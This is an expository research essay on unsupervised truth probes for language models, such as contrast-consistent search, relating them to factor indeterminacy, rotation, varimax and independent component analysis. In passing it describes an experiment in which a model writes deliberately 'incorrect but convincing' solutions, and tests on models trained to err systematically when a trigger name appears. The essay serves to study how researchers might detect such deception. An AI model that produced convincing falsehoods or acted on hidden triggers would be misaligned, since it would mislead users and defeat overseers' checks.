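Coherence and mutual predictability treat rare worldviews differently, which matters for rival features. If only 1 percent of people use mayonnaise on both and the remaining 99 percent are divided equally among the other four combinations, mayonnaise on both becomes by far the least coherent of the five. It still has the highest possible mutual predictability, because either choice makes the other certain, while mustard leaves even odds between ketchup and something else. ICM's formula therefore doesn't penalize a worldview for being rare, as long as its parts imply one another. Coherence does, but only once per worldview. Over thousands of labels, that penalty becomes small compared with the sum of the individual predictions, so a rare worldview whose parts imply one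 another can score highest under either measure.

Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee for their approach in a setting that also includes some labelled examples. The guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the correct answers. They note that it concerns the worst case and doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in practice. Their experimental result is more suggestive. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and also solutions that were meant to be "incorrect but convincing". A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. It assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions than to the honest ones when each was scored separately. But the honest solutions scored higher on how much the solutions in a group helped to predict one another.

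So true answers may support each other better than false ones do, and a search for coherence would then tend towards truth even though its formula has no term for truth. The false solutions in the experiment had to be convincing, but their errors did not have to match from one solution to the next. Errors that all follow from a single mistaken view would be far easier to predict from one another.

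## What is factor indeterminacy, and does it affect a probe?

A model might well compute the rival features considered so far, such as a character's opinion. Factor indeterminacy is a more basic problem, which comes from factor analysis. Even when analysts know exactly how strongly a factor influences every test, many different variables can serve as that factor. If truth probes had the same problem, a researcher could have the right direction in the activations and still not know what the model believes.

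### Three gaps in the factor model

Steiger describes three respects in which the factor model may not be unique. Each remains after an analyst has dealt with the one before.

The first concerns the unique variances. A test's unique variance is the part of its variance that the common factors don't explain. With one factor and only two tests, the correlation fixes the product of the loadings but neither loading, so the unique variances are open too. Four tests with two factors have the same trouble. More tests usually cure it. According to Steiger, the unique variances of $p$ tests with $m$ factors are almost certainly identified if

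$$(p-m)^2 > p+m$$

Ten tests with three factors pass easily, since 49 is more than 13. Nobody had established the exact conditions when Steiger wrote.

The next gap, rotation, arises whenever there are two or more factors. If three verbal tests load 0.8 on a verbal factor, three spatial tests load 0.8 on a spatial factor, and the factors are uncorrelated, then tests of the same kind correlate at 0.64 and tests of different kinds at 0. An analyst can replace these factors with two mixtures of them, one for general ability and one for being better at words than at shapes. All six tests load 0.57 on general ability. On the other mixture, the verbal tests load 0.57 and the spatial tests −0.57. Two verbal tests still correlate at 0.57² + 0.57², which is 0.64 with unrounded loadings, and a verbal and a spatial test still correlate at 0.57² − 0.57² = 0. Both descriptions fit the data equally well,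 so analysts choose between them by some other standard, such as a preference for loadings that are mostly near zero.

With one factor, rotation can change only the sign. Factor indeterminacy means that the factor is not unique even when an analyst knows the sign, the loadings and the unique variances.

### Wilson against Spearman

The mathematician Edwin B. Wilson noticed the problem soon after Spearman published *The Abilities of Man* in 1927. At a dinner at Harvard, Wilson tried to explain to Spearman that the general factor of intelligence might not be unique, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument. Wilson published it in 1928. Spearman replied with the articles "The Uniqueness of 'g'" and "The Uniqueness and Exactness of g", and several statisticians joined the debate, which continued into the 1930s.

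Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels*, found that psychologists somehow lost or forgot this debate while they were developing and popularising factor analysis with several factors. Louis Guttman gave a general treatment of indeterminacy in 1955, but the dispute only revived in earnest in the 1970s, with arguments much like the old ones. Indeterminacy has never become common knowledge. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, complains that few textbooks on multivariate statistics mention it, even though Wilson, one of the critics, was president of the American Statistical Association in 1929.

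### Two factors for the same four items

Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, uses a test of four items with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on one factor. Write $y_1$ to $y_4$ for the item scores and $f$ for the factor, and give them all mean zero and variance one. The model is

$$y_i = \lambda_i f + e_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the loading and $e_i$ is the remainder. The correlations between items, which are again products of loadings, run from 0.48 for the first two items to 0.20 for the last two. Assume that the analyst has tested unlimited numbers of people and knows all these figures exactly.

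We can build a factor for this test in two steps. The first is to find $\hat f$, the weighted sum of the items that comes closest to the factor. Finding such a sum is ordinary regression, which normally requires values of $f$, and nobody has those. But the weights depend only on how the items correlate with one another and with $f$. The correlations with $f$ are the loadings, which the analyst knows. The result is

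$$\hat f = 0.575\,y_1 + 0.243\,y_2 + 0.173\,y_3 + 0.123\,y_4$$

The variance of $\hat f$ is also the share of the factor's variance that the items account for, called the squared multiple correlation, $R^2$. For a single factor it is

$$R^2 = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i^2}{1-\lambda_i^2}$$

For the four items, $S$ is 1.78 + 0.56 + 0.33 + 0.19 = 2.86, so $R^2$ is 2.86/3.86, or about 0.74.

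The factor should have variance one, so 0.26 is missing. The second step supplies it. Take any variable $u$ that has mean zero and variance 0.26 and is uncorrelated with all four items, and set

$$f = \hat f + u$$

This $f$ meets every requirement of the model. Its variance is 0.74 + 0.26 = 1. Its correlation with item $i$ is $\lambda_i$, because $\hat f$ already has that covariance with the item and $u$ adds nothing to it. Now define the remainders as whatever is left over, $e_i = y_i - \lambda_i f$. Each is uncorrelated with the factor, since

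$$\operatorname{cov}(e_i, f) = \lambda_i - \lambda_i \cdot 1 = 0$$

and any two of them are uncorrelated with each other:

$$\operatorname{cov}(e_i, e_j) = \lambda_i\lambda_j - \lambda_i\lambda_j - \lambda_i\lambda_j + \lambda_i\lambda_j = 0$$

Guttman proved that the converse holds too, so every possible common factor for these items is $\hat f$ plus some such $u$.

This argument does not depend on where $u$ comes from. For example, we could roll a die for each test taker, subtract 3.5 from the roll and multiply by 0.298. The result has variance 0.26 and is unrelated to the items. Adding it to $\hat f$ gives a common factor that explains all the correlations perfectly, even though about a quarter of its variance comes from the die.

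Opposite faces of a die add up to seven, so using the bottom face instead of the top one turns $u$ into $-u$. We call the factor built from the bottom face $f^*$. Three imaginary test takers show how much the choice of face can matter.

| Test taker | $\hat f$ | Top face | $f$ | $f^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.60 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 5 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| Clara | −0.50 | 6 | 0.24 | −1.24 |

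By $f$, Ben is the ablest and Anna the least able. By $f^*$, Anna is the ablest and Clara the least able. Across the whole population, the correlation between the two factors is

$$\operatorname{cov}(\hat f + u,\; \hat f - u) = R^2 - (1 - R^2) = 2R^2 - 1$$

which is 2(0.74) − 1 = 0.48. This is the lowest correlation that any two factors for these items can have, because no variable is further from $u$ than $-u$. The formula $2R^2 - 1$ is Guttman's. As Johnson points out, a correlation of 0.48 means that one of the factors predicts only 23 percent of the variance of the other.

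The distribution of the factor is also undetermined. Johnson compares a normally distributed $u$ with a strongly skewed one. The skewed version implies that a few people have exceptionally high ability, with no comparable group at the low end. We cannot tell from the items which is right. Without an assumption about the shape of $u$, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 95 percent of people have a factor value within about 2.3 of their $\hat f$, which is too wide a range to be much use when the factor's standard deviation is one.

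### Why a weighted sum cannot be the factor

Standard statistical software more or less drops $u$ and treats $\hat f$ as the ability when it prints "factor scores". Johnson criticises this because it leaves the uncertainty about $u$ out of the results.

But a common factor must leave the items uncorrelated among people who have the same amount of it, and $\hat f$ does not. Among people with equal $\hat f$, anyone who did better than the others on the first item must have done worse on something else, because their weighted sums are equal. So the items correlate negatively among these people, and the correlation between the first two items is −0.63. Every other weighted sum of the items has the same problem, and Johnson proves that none of them can be the common factor.

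Counting dimensions gives the same result. The factor and the four remainders are five uncorrelated variables. Weighted sums of four item scores can produce at most four such variables, so at least one dimension has to come from outside the test. Johnson concludes that the common factor in a linear model of this kind can account for the correlations or be determinate, but not both.

Factor indeterminacy is different from rotation. When analysts rotate verbal and spatial ability into general ability and a contrast, they mix two given variables, whereas changing $u$ introduces a new one. Johnson notes that people often confuse the two problems. A good remedy for rotation does not remove the indeterminacy that comes from $u$.

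### More people and more items

Testing more people doesn't help either, since the example already assumes that the analyst knows the population's correlations. More items do help, because each adds a term to $S$. If every loading is 0.5, each item adds 0.25/0.75, or one third. With $n$ items, $S$ is then $n/3$ and

$$R^2 = \frac{n}{n+3}, \qquad 2R^2 - 1 = \frac{n-3}{n+3}$$

| Items with loading 0.5 | $R^2$ | Lowest correlation between two factors |
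|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 297 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In *Factor Indeterminacy in Generalizability Theory*, Ward plots these two quantities for the same case and shows that $R^2$ here equals the reliability of the whole test, which test designers already calculate. So whatever makes a test more reliable also makes its factor less indeterminate. Ward advises against scales of fewer than six to eight items. That minimum seems low when loadings are 0.5, because two factors that both fit an eight-item scale can have a correlation as low as 0.45.

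McDonald's *The Measurement of Factor Indeterminacy* argues that the lowest correlation is the wrong measure because the factor is one definite variable whose values we don't know. On that view, the figure to report for Johnson's test would be the correlation between $\hat f$ and the factor, which is the square root of 0.74, or 0.86. This is much higher than the lowest correlation of 0.48, although both numbers describe the same test.

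### A probe's score is a component

A linear probe's score is not itself subject to factor indeterminacy, because it is a weighted sum of observed numbers and therefore a component. Once the direction and offset are given, two researchers who apply the probe to the same text get the same number, since the score contains no $u$.

Steiger presents the argument for components through an analogy with cooking. You can tell someone what is in a dish by listing its ingredients and their amounts, and a component's weights are such a list. Analysts tend to interpret a common factor by its loadings instead, which can differ from its weights.

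A probe's weights can differ a lot from the loadings. Suppose one entry of the activation is the model's belief plus interference from the length of the text, and another entry contains only the interference. Subtracting the second entry from the first gives exactly the belief. The second entry has a loading of zero because belief doesn't affect it, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first entry's. So a large weight in a truth probe does not show that the entry it multiplies is related to truth.

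Factor indeterminacy can affect a probe when someone claims that its score measures belief. Belief is then the unobserved variable, and the score is at best its estimate $\hat f$. How large the undetermined part $u$ can be depends on how the activations encode belief.

One reason to expect little indeterminacy is the number of entries in a model's activation vector, which is 4,096 for GPT-J. If belief had a loading of only 0.1 on each entry, so that it explained 1 percent of each entry's variance, $R^2$ would be 0.98, and two equally good candidates for belief would have to correlate at 0.95 or more. Few mental tests come close to that minimum correlation.

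However, the calculation assumes that the remainders are uncorrelated, as the factor model requires. Activations don't satisfy that assumption, because the remainder in each entry comes mostly from other features, which affect many entries at once. These correlations may make belief easier to recover, as in the example with text length, where two entries were enough to recover it perfectly. But they may also make it harder. If the sentiment of a text shifted every entry in the same proportions as belief does, no weighted sum could separate the two, even with four thousand entries.

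The more important reason is that researchers with access to a language model can record everything it computes about a text, whereas test scores always leave out something about a person's ability. The model computes all of this from the text and its own fixed weights. If the model's belief is a quantity that it computes while processing the text, then the belief is a function of the recorded numbers and cannot be a variable that depends on dice rolls.

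The consistency constraint alone would not exclude the dice, just as it does not exclude coin tosses. But the activations contain no trace of the rolls, which excludes the dice.

Suppose also that belief is a weighted sum of the entries in the layer that the probe reads. Then $R^2$ is 1 and factor indeterminacy vanishes. Steiger mentions the corresponding case in factor analysis, where factors become components as the unique variances shrink to zero. The researcher must still choose a direction, a problem that resembles rotation much more than it resembles Wilson's problem. Every direction gives a determinate score, so a researcher who picks the wrong one gets exact values of a variable other than belief.

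### Beliefs that a linear score misses

Belief might not be a weighted sum of the entries. Suppose one entry is 1 if the statement without its "not" is true and −1 if it is false, and another is 1 for texts without "not" and −1 for texts with it. "Cats are not mammals" then has the entries 1 and −1. The text as a whole is true when the two entries are equal, so its truth value (1 for true, −1 for false) is their product. If all four combinations are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with both entries.

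A linear probe that reads these two entries has an $R^2$ of 0. Guttman's formula then gives −1, meaning that a variable and its exact opposite fit equally well. But multiplying the two entries gives the truth value without error. Here $u$ is a function of the activation that linear probes cannot express, not noise from outside the model.

A more flexible probe closes this gap, but it can also express many more rival features. With no restriction, it can fit any labelling of the questions. So a researcher has to weigh the risk that a linear probe misses part of the belief against the risk that a flexible one fits something else.

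Belief might also be spread over several layers or tokens. Suppose it is the sum of two uncorrelated parts of equal variance, one of which appears only in layer 10 and the other only in layer 20. A probe on layer 10 can then reach an $R^2$ of at most 0.5. At that value, two candidates that fit the layer equally well may be uncorrelated with each other. Reading both layers solves this problem, and it takes some computing time but no new theory. However, reading more of the model also adds directions to choose from, so choosing one becomes harder even as $u$ becomes smaller.

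A third possibility, which is harder to deal with, is that we may want to define the model's belief about cats as something that shows in many situations, such as when the model answers a quiz, gives advice about a pet, or corrects someone else's essay. The activation for "Are cats mammals? Yes" records everything the model computes, but only in one of these situations, so belief in this wider sense is not a function of that activation. This kind of belief resembles ability, with each context as one more test, so the classical gap returns.

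More questions in the same format are like more test takers. They improve the estimate of the probe's direction but do not change $u$. Putting the same statements into new contexts is like adding items to the test, which reduces indeterminacy in the factor model.

### Whether new variables settle which factor it is

In the table for loadings of 0.5, the lowest correlation between two factors approaches 1 as the number of items grows. But Mulaik and McDonald (1978), in *The Effect of Additional Variables on Factor Indeterminacy*, showed that adding items need not tell us which of the original factors, $f$ or $f^*$, was the right one. An infinite series of new items can fit the same one-factor model as the old items and completely determine the factor of the enlarged test, but a different infinite series may do the same and determine a different factor.

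Johnson's four items and the dice can serve as an example. Suppose one psychologist adds items that depend on $f$, each with a loading of 0.5 and its own remainder. Any two of the new items correlate at 0.25, and each correlates with the first old item at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The old and new items together fit a one-factor model in which the old loadings are unchanged. As the number of new items grows, $R^2$ approaches 1, and the factor is $f$.

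Suppose a second psychologist does the same with $f^*$. The correlations within this enlarged test are the same as in the first, but its factor is $f^*$, which correlates with $f$ at only 0.48. Both enlarged tests have hardly any indeterminacy left, yet they rank the original test takers quite differently.

They would discover this by giving both series to the same people. An item from the first series correlates with an item from the second at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.12, whereas two items from the same series correlate at 0.25, so the pooled items don't fit a single factor. But the four original items give no reason to prefer either extension.

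The dice example is artificial, but a similar problem arises when researchers build ordinary tests. Johnson imagines that the four items are tasks in mentally rotating objects, and that someone adds a fifth that tests keeping one's bearings while walking through a town. The factor of the five items might be the ability to rotate objects, measured a little better, or a broader spatial ability. Johnson suspects there may be no fact about which it is. That seems right unless the researcher had already said which ability the test was meant to measure.

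Some psychometricians answer that a factor belongs to a whole domain of possible items, and that any actual test is a sample from that domain. McDonald (2003), in *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice*, holds that an infinite domain of items defines an attribute uniquely. This is true only under certain conditions, and Rozeboom, in *The Determinacy of Common Factors in Large Item Domains*, derives bounds that show when an infinite domain determines its factors. The formula for $R^2$ gives a case where it does not. If successive items contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to $S$, then $S$ never exceeds 1 and $R^2$ never exceeds 0.5, however many items there are.

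Steiger objects that the appeal to a domain is circular. Its defenders assume that the factors in the present tests will also account for infinitely many tests that nobody has given, but they don't say how to define the domain without mentioning those factors. If the domain of intelligence items consists of the items that measure intelligence, it can't help establish what intelligence is. Steiger also thinks the assumption is almost certainly false, because new tests practically never fit exactly the same factors as the old ones.

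Mulaik later proposed extending a test one study at a time, checking each time whether the earlier factors hold up. Steiger replied that if they do, the factor is only as determinate as the largest study so far makes it, and the same formula for alternative factors applies to that study. If they don't, the analyst can say that the new tests came from the wrong domain or that the new population was different, and most such explanations are untestable. The reply is a little harsh, because a factor that holds up through several extensions has passed checks it could have failed. But this doesn't show that a different series of extensions would have led to the same factor.

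The charge of circularity is weaker when someone can define the domain without referring to the factor. For example, anyone can list the additions of two-digit numbers without a theory of arithmetical ability. Probe researchers can often do the same. They can generate thousands of statements from a template such as "The city of X is in Y", then use a second template to put the same statements into a quiz and a third to put them into a letter, all without assuming anything about what the model believes. They can then test whether one score accounts for all of these contexts.

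Belief is supposed to extend beyond any list of templates, though. Suppose one research group adds exam questions to its contexts, another adds fiction, and each finds a single feature shared by all its own contexts. If the two features differ, the first group may say that a model writing fiction is not expressing its beliefs. That may well be true, but the group needs a reason other than its own probe failing on fiction.

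## What selects one direction when many fit equally well?

A linear probe's score can be computed exactly for any direction, so the researcher's problem is which direction to choose. Factor analysts have had this problem since the 1930s, when they began to work with several factors at once. They developed rules that can often separate two features from mixtures of the two. Applied to activations, such a rule may isolate truth or a rival feature, and the researcher can't tell which from the rule alone.

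### Rotated factors and a two-feature example

In the factor model $y = Fx + e$, suppose that the factors $x$ are uncorrelated and have variance one. The model then implies that the covariances between the tests are

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + U$$

where $U$ contains the unique variances. Take any rotation $T$, which is a square table of numbers with $TT^\top = I$. Replace the loadings $F$ by $FT$ and the factors $x$ by $T^\top x$. Then

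$$(FT)(T^\top x) = Fx, \qquad (FT)(FT)^\top = F\,TT^\top F^\top = FF^\top$$

The part of each person's scores that comes from the factors stays the same (first equation), and so do all the covariances (second equation). If the analyst also lets the factors correlate, as Steiger does in the general model, there is even more freedom, because $T$ can be any invertible matrix.

An example with two features shows what this means for a probe. Suppose that each prompt reports how Alice answered the question. Let $t_i$ be 1 if the right answer to question $i$ is yes and −1 if it is no. Let $a_i$ be 1 if Alice said yes and −1 if she said no. Truth and Alice's opinion are independent, and each takes the value 1 on half the questions. Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation cancels everything else and leaves

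$$d_i = t_i\,u + a_i\,v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular vectors. If both have length one, the same differences can be written as

$$d_i = \frac{t_i + a_i}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u+v}{\sqrt2} \;+\; \frac{t_i - a_i}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{u-v}{\sqrt2}$$

The two mixtures of truth and opinion are also uncorrelated and have variance one, so the covariances give no reason to prefer $t$ and $a$.

The top principal component chooses by variance. Along a direction at angle $\varphi$ from $u$ towards $v$, the variance of the differences is

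$$|u|^2\cos^2\varphi + |v|^2\sin^2\varphi$$

If $u$ is longer, the variance is largest at $\varphi = 0$ and the top component is truth. If $v$ is longer, the top component is Alice's opinion. If the lengths are equal, every direction has the same variance, and chance variation in the sample determines the top component. If the sample is also balanced, any nonzero correlation between $t$ and $a$ makes the top component an exactly equal mixture of truth and Alice's opinion. With 600 pairs, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.04.

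Unbalanced questions shift the choice towards the rival. If nine answers in ten are yes, the variance of $t$ falls from 1 to 0.36, and $u$ must be at least 1.67 times as long as $v$ for the method to select truth. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that such imbalance can stop CCS and related methods from finding truth.

### Simple structure, varimax and restrictions set in advance

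The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1935 that analysts should choose the rotation with the most loadings near zero, a pattern he called simple structure. In the earlier case of three verbal and three spatial tests, half the loadings on the original factors are zero and none of the loadings on the mixtures are, so simple structure favours the original factors, verbal and spatial ability.

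*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) reproduces Thurstone's five criteria for choosing a rotation. For example, every test should have at least one loading of zero, and for any two factors, several tests should load on one but not the other. A plot of the loadings on two factors that meet these criteria shows two streaks of points running out from the origin. Thurstone thought the criteria were probably enough to make the solution unique, but he could not prove it. He found his rotations by hand and advised caution when the plot showed no streaks.

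Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, turned the idea into a formula. If $\ell_{jk}$ is the loading of test $j$ on factor $k$ after rotation and there are $p$ tests, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises

$$\sum_k \left[\frac1p\sum_j \ell_{jk}^4 - \Big(\frac1p\sum_j \ell_{jk}^2\Big)^2\right]$$

For each factor, the bracket is the variance of the squared loadings, which is large when some loadings are big and the rest are near zero. On the verbal and spatial factors, each squared loading is either 0.64 or 0, so the two variances sum to 0.20. On the two mixtures, every squared loading is 0.32, so the sum is zero.

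The weak point is the assumption of simple structure, which Steiger questions. In the two-feature example, the loadings are the entries of $u$ and $v$. If $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$, varimax recovers truth and opinion. But if $u = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $v = (0.71, -0.71)$, the first entry of the difference is $0.71(t+a)$ and the second is $0.71(t-a)$. The mixtures $t+a$ and $t-a$ then have the simplest loadings, so varimax returns them instead. There is no obvious reason why a model would store truth in a few dedicated entries.

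In confirmatory factor analysis, which Karl Jöreskog put into general form in 1969, the analyst sets certain loadings to zero in advance, on theoretical grounds, and estimates the others, instead of searching for a simple pattern. If the two factors are uncorrelated, one zero can be enough to fix the rotation, except for changes of sign. For example, if the analyst assumes that the first verbal test does not depend on spatial ability, any other rotation would violate that assumption by giving the test a spatial loading. The remaining five zeros are then predictions that can be tested against the data.

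To use this approach on a probe, a researcher would need to know of an entry in the activation that responds to truth but not to Alice's opinion. Psychologists can often defend such a claim because they write their own tests, but nobody designs the individual entries of an activation.

### What the shape of the distribution adds

Rotation leaves covariances unchanged, but covariances are only a summary of the data. In the example, which has four kinds of question, the scores look quite different from one direction to another (when $u$ and $v$ have length one).

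| Right answer | Alice's answer | Score along $u$ | Score along $v$ | Score along the equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| yes | no | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| no | no | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |

The questions fall on the corners of a square in the plane of $u$ and $v$. The two features run parallel to the square's sides, and the mixtures run along its diagonals. The mixtures are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever $t + a$ is zero, $t - a$ is not.

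Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are independent, so it finds the sides of the square. It recovers the factors only up to order and sign, because a quarter turn or a reflection maps the square onto itself while swapping the features or reversing their signs.

This would fail if $t$ and $a$ were Gaussian, because the plot would be a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. According to Maxwell's 1860 theorem, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables with this property. Rohe and Zeng use the theorem to explain why textbooks prove that all rotations fit equally well, yet report that factors rotated with varimax are easier to interpret. The proof assumes Gaussian factors, but real factors are often far from Gaussian.

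Their theorem measures the departure by kurtosis, the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its average second power. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, and a higher value indicates heavier tails. If the factors are independent, have variance one and all have kurtosis above 3, then with unlimited data, applying varimax to the factor scores returns the original factors, up to order and sign. Thurstone's preference for zeros helps meet the kurtosis condition, because any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time (but not always) has kurtosis above 3. If Alice gave an opinion on only one question in ten, and $a$ were zero on the others, its kurtosis would be 10. *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"* (Han, 2022) examines when varimax still works as the excess over 3 shrinks or the number of factors grows.

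The truth variable in the example does not meet the condition. A variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has kurtosis 1, the lowest possible value, and the equal mixture has kurtosis 2. Varimax on the scores selects the higher kurtosis, so it would return the mixtures. Versions of ICA that maximize the distance of kurtosis from 3, in either direction, return $t$ and $a$.

ICA by kurtosis can also fail when the features are not independent. Suppose Alice is right nine times in ten, so the correlation between $t$ and $a$ is 0.8. ICA first rescales the data so that the variance is equal in all directions, and then returns $t+a$ and $t-a$. Because $t-a$ is zero on nine questions in ten, its kurtosis is 10, which is higher than that of either original feature. Choosing the direction with the lowest kurtosis would still give $t$ or $a$.

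### When the features may combine in nonlinear ways

ICA assumes that the data are a weighted sum of the factors. Researchers cannot assume this when they try to learn "disentangled" representations of images, in which separate numbers stand for, say, an object's shape and its position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such representations is impossible without further assumptions.

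The theorem shows that for two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while almost everywhere each coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$. One way to build such a function is to stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching. If some process turns $z$ into images, another process turns $f(z)$ into the same images with the same frequencies. The images alone therefore cannot determine which set of factors a method should recover, however many images it has.

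This does not contradict the results on ICA, which assume a linear process. The second process is generally not linear, even if the first is.

The theorem does not cover $t$ and $a$, which take only two values and have no density, but something similar happens to them. Let $c = ta$, which is 1 when Alice is right and −1 when she is wrong. Then $c$ is independent of $t$ and also of $a$. The differences can be written as $d = t\,(u + c\,v)$, where the factors are truth and whether Alice is right, or as $d = a\,(c\,u + v)$, where the factors are what Alice says and whether she is right, and truth is derived from them. Both descriptions fit perfectly, as does $d = t\,u + a\,v$. Only the requirement that the features add up linearly favours $t$ and $a$.

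A method may still succeed if its built-in biases happen to match the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

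### What CCS selects in the example

Suppose that, after mean subtraction, the two halves of each pair are exact opposites, $d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. For a probe without an offset, $p(x_i^-)$ then equals $1 - p(x_i^+)$ whatever the direction, and the consistency loss is always zero. The rule about negation therefore has no influence on the choice between truth, opinion and mixtures. The confidence loss makes the choice alone. For each question it is

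$$\sigma\big(-\tfrac12\,|\theta^\top d_i|\big)^2$$

The equal mixture scores zero on every question that Alice gets wrong. Both halves of those pairs get a probability of 0.5, so each pair has a loss of 0.25. Alice gets half the questions wrong, so the average loss cannot fall below 0.125. The table gives the average loss for three directions when $u$ and $v$ have equal length. The columns differ in the size of the weights, measured by the score that a pure direction gives before $\sigma$ is applied.

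| Direction | Size 1 | Size 3 | Size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along $u$ or $v$ | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 20 degrees away from $u$ | 0.087 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Equal mixture | 0.144 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

For any fixed size of the weights, the pure directions have the lowest loss. Turning $\theta$ away from $u$ makes some scores larger in magnitude and others smaller, while their average square stays the same. The larger scores reduce the confidence loss by less than the smaller ones increase it, so the loss is lowest when all scores have the same magnitude, which is also when kurtosis is lowest. The confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues added to exclude a useless solution, therefore does roughly what ICA does, in a form that suits two-valued features.

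If $v$ is longer than $u$, Alice's opinion has the lowest loss for weights of a given size. But truth is still a local minimum, since any small turn away from $u$ raises the loss, so a CCS run that starts close to truth can end there. Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which in this example would discard the truthful run.

Without a limit on the weights, CCS does not select a single direction. When the lengths are equal, every direction less than 45 degrees from $u$ gives a score with the same sign as $t$, and large enough weights bring its loss as close to zero as we like. These directions form a cone, and the plane divides into four such cones, one for each of the classifiers $t$, $a$ and their reversals. A linear probe without an offset cannot compute the fifth candidate, whether Alice is right, because that requires multiplying $t$ by $a$.

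So the selection rule removes the continuous range of mixtures but doesn't determine which feature is truth. Choosing one of the four classifiers takes two bits, which the right answers to two questions would supply if Alice is right about one and wrong about the other. More pairs of the same kind would not help, because $t$ and $a$ are interchangeable in the formula for $d_i$. If one vector is longer, the rule can break the tie, but a vector's length measures salience rather than truth.

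### How much work the contrast pairs do

If the consistency loss has so little influence, the contrast pairs are the most likely reason CCS often finds truth. In the 2022 results, classifying answers by the top principal component of the pair differences came within two points of CCS's average accuracy.

EleutherAI (2024), in *VINC-S*, gives a reason for this. EleutherAI is a research group that tried to improve on CCS. Write $s^+$ and $s^-$ for the scores of the two halves along some direction. The top principal component of the differences maximises

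$$\operatorname{Var}(s^+ - s^-) = \operatorname{Var}(s^+) + \operatorname{Var}(s^-) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(s^+, s^-)$$

The first two terms reward scores that are spread out, much as the confidence loss does. The last rewards pairs whose halves get opposite scores, as the consistency loss does. Taking the difference therefore gives the method both aims of CCS without using probabilities or a logical rule. The same method also finds features unrelated to logic. In older systems that assign one vector to each word, differences such as "she" minus "he" vary most along a direction that tracks gender.

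The exact form of the loss also seems to matter little. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry et al., 2023) introduces a different loss, based on the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its halves, and reports a setting at which the probe's weights were very similar to those of CCS. But the pairs do not explain everything. On the full stop after the answer, CCS sometimes found truth where the top component missed it.

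### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Finding a top principal component is an eigenvalue problem. An eigenvector of a square table of numbers is a vector that is only stretched or shrunk when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor. Standard routines compute all the eigenvectors and eigenvalues exactly, without the random starting point that CCS needs.

EleutherAI gave separate weights to the spread of the scores and to the opposition between a statement's score and its negation's, and added two further terms. One favours equal scores for paraphrases, and the other uses labels where they exist. The best direction is still the top eigenvector of a single matrix. Its sign is arbitrary, so the group set it with labelled examples. They tested the method on models that researchers had trained to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. All the differences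 were small, and the group regards the project's empirical side as largely unsuccessful. The spread term turned out to be important, although the group had suspected it was unprincipled. Averaged over all layers, the opposition term made results worse.

Schouten and Bloem start from a flaw in the consistency loss. A probe can satisfy it by choosing a direction along which the activations hardly vary, since all scores are then close to 0.5. What matters, they argue, is whether the scores of the two halves cancel to an unusual degree, given how much they vary. One of their versions subtracts the variance of the individual scores from the variance of each pair's summed scores. Most of the terms drop out, and the method looks for the direction of length one that minimises

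$$\sum_i s_i^+\,s_i^-$$

This is most negative when the two halves get large scores of opposite sign. The eigenvalue version matched CCS almost exactly where CCS was reliable across 30 random seeds, and scored between CCS's lowest and highest results where CCS was erratic. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS scored from 49 to 90 percent depending on the seed, and the eigenvalue version scored 82 percent.

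In the two-feature example, $s_i^-$ is always $-s_i^+$, so this method reduces to principal components and has the same tie when $u$ and $v$ are equally long. Any eigenvalue method of this kind has that tie, because it uses only averages of products of two entries, and rotation can leave those unchanged. A second version divides by the variance instead of subtracting it, and in the example all directions in the plane tie, whatever the lengths of $u$ and $v$. The recast methods are easier to compute and understand than CCS, but unlike CCS they don't favor scores with two values.

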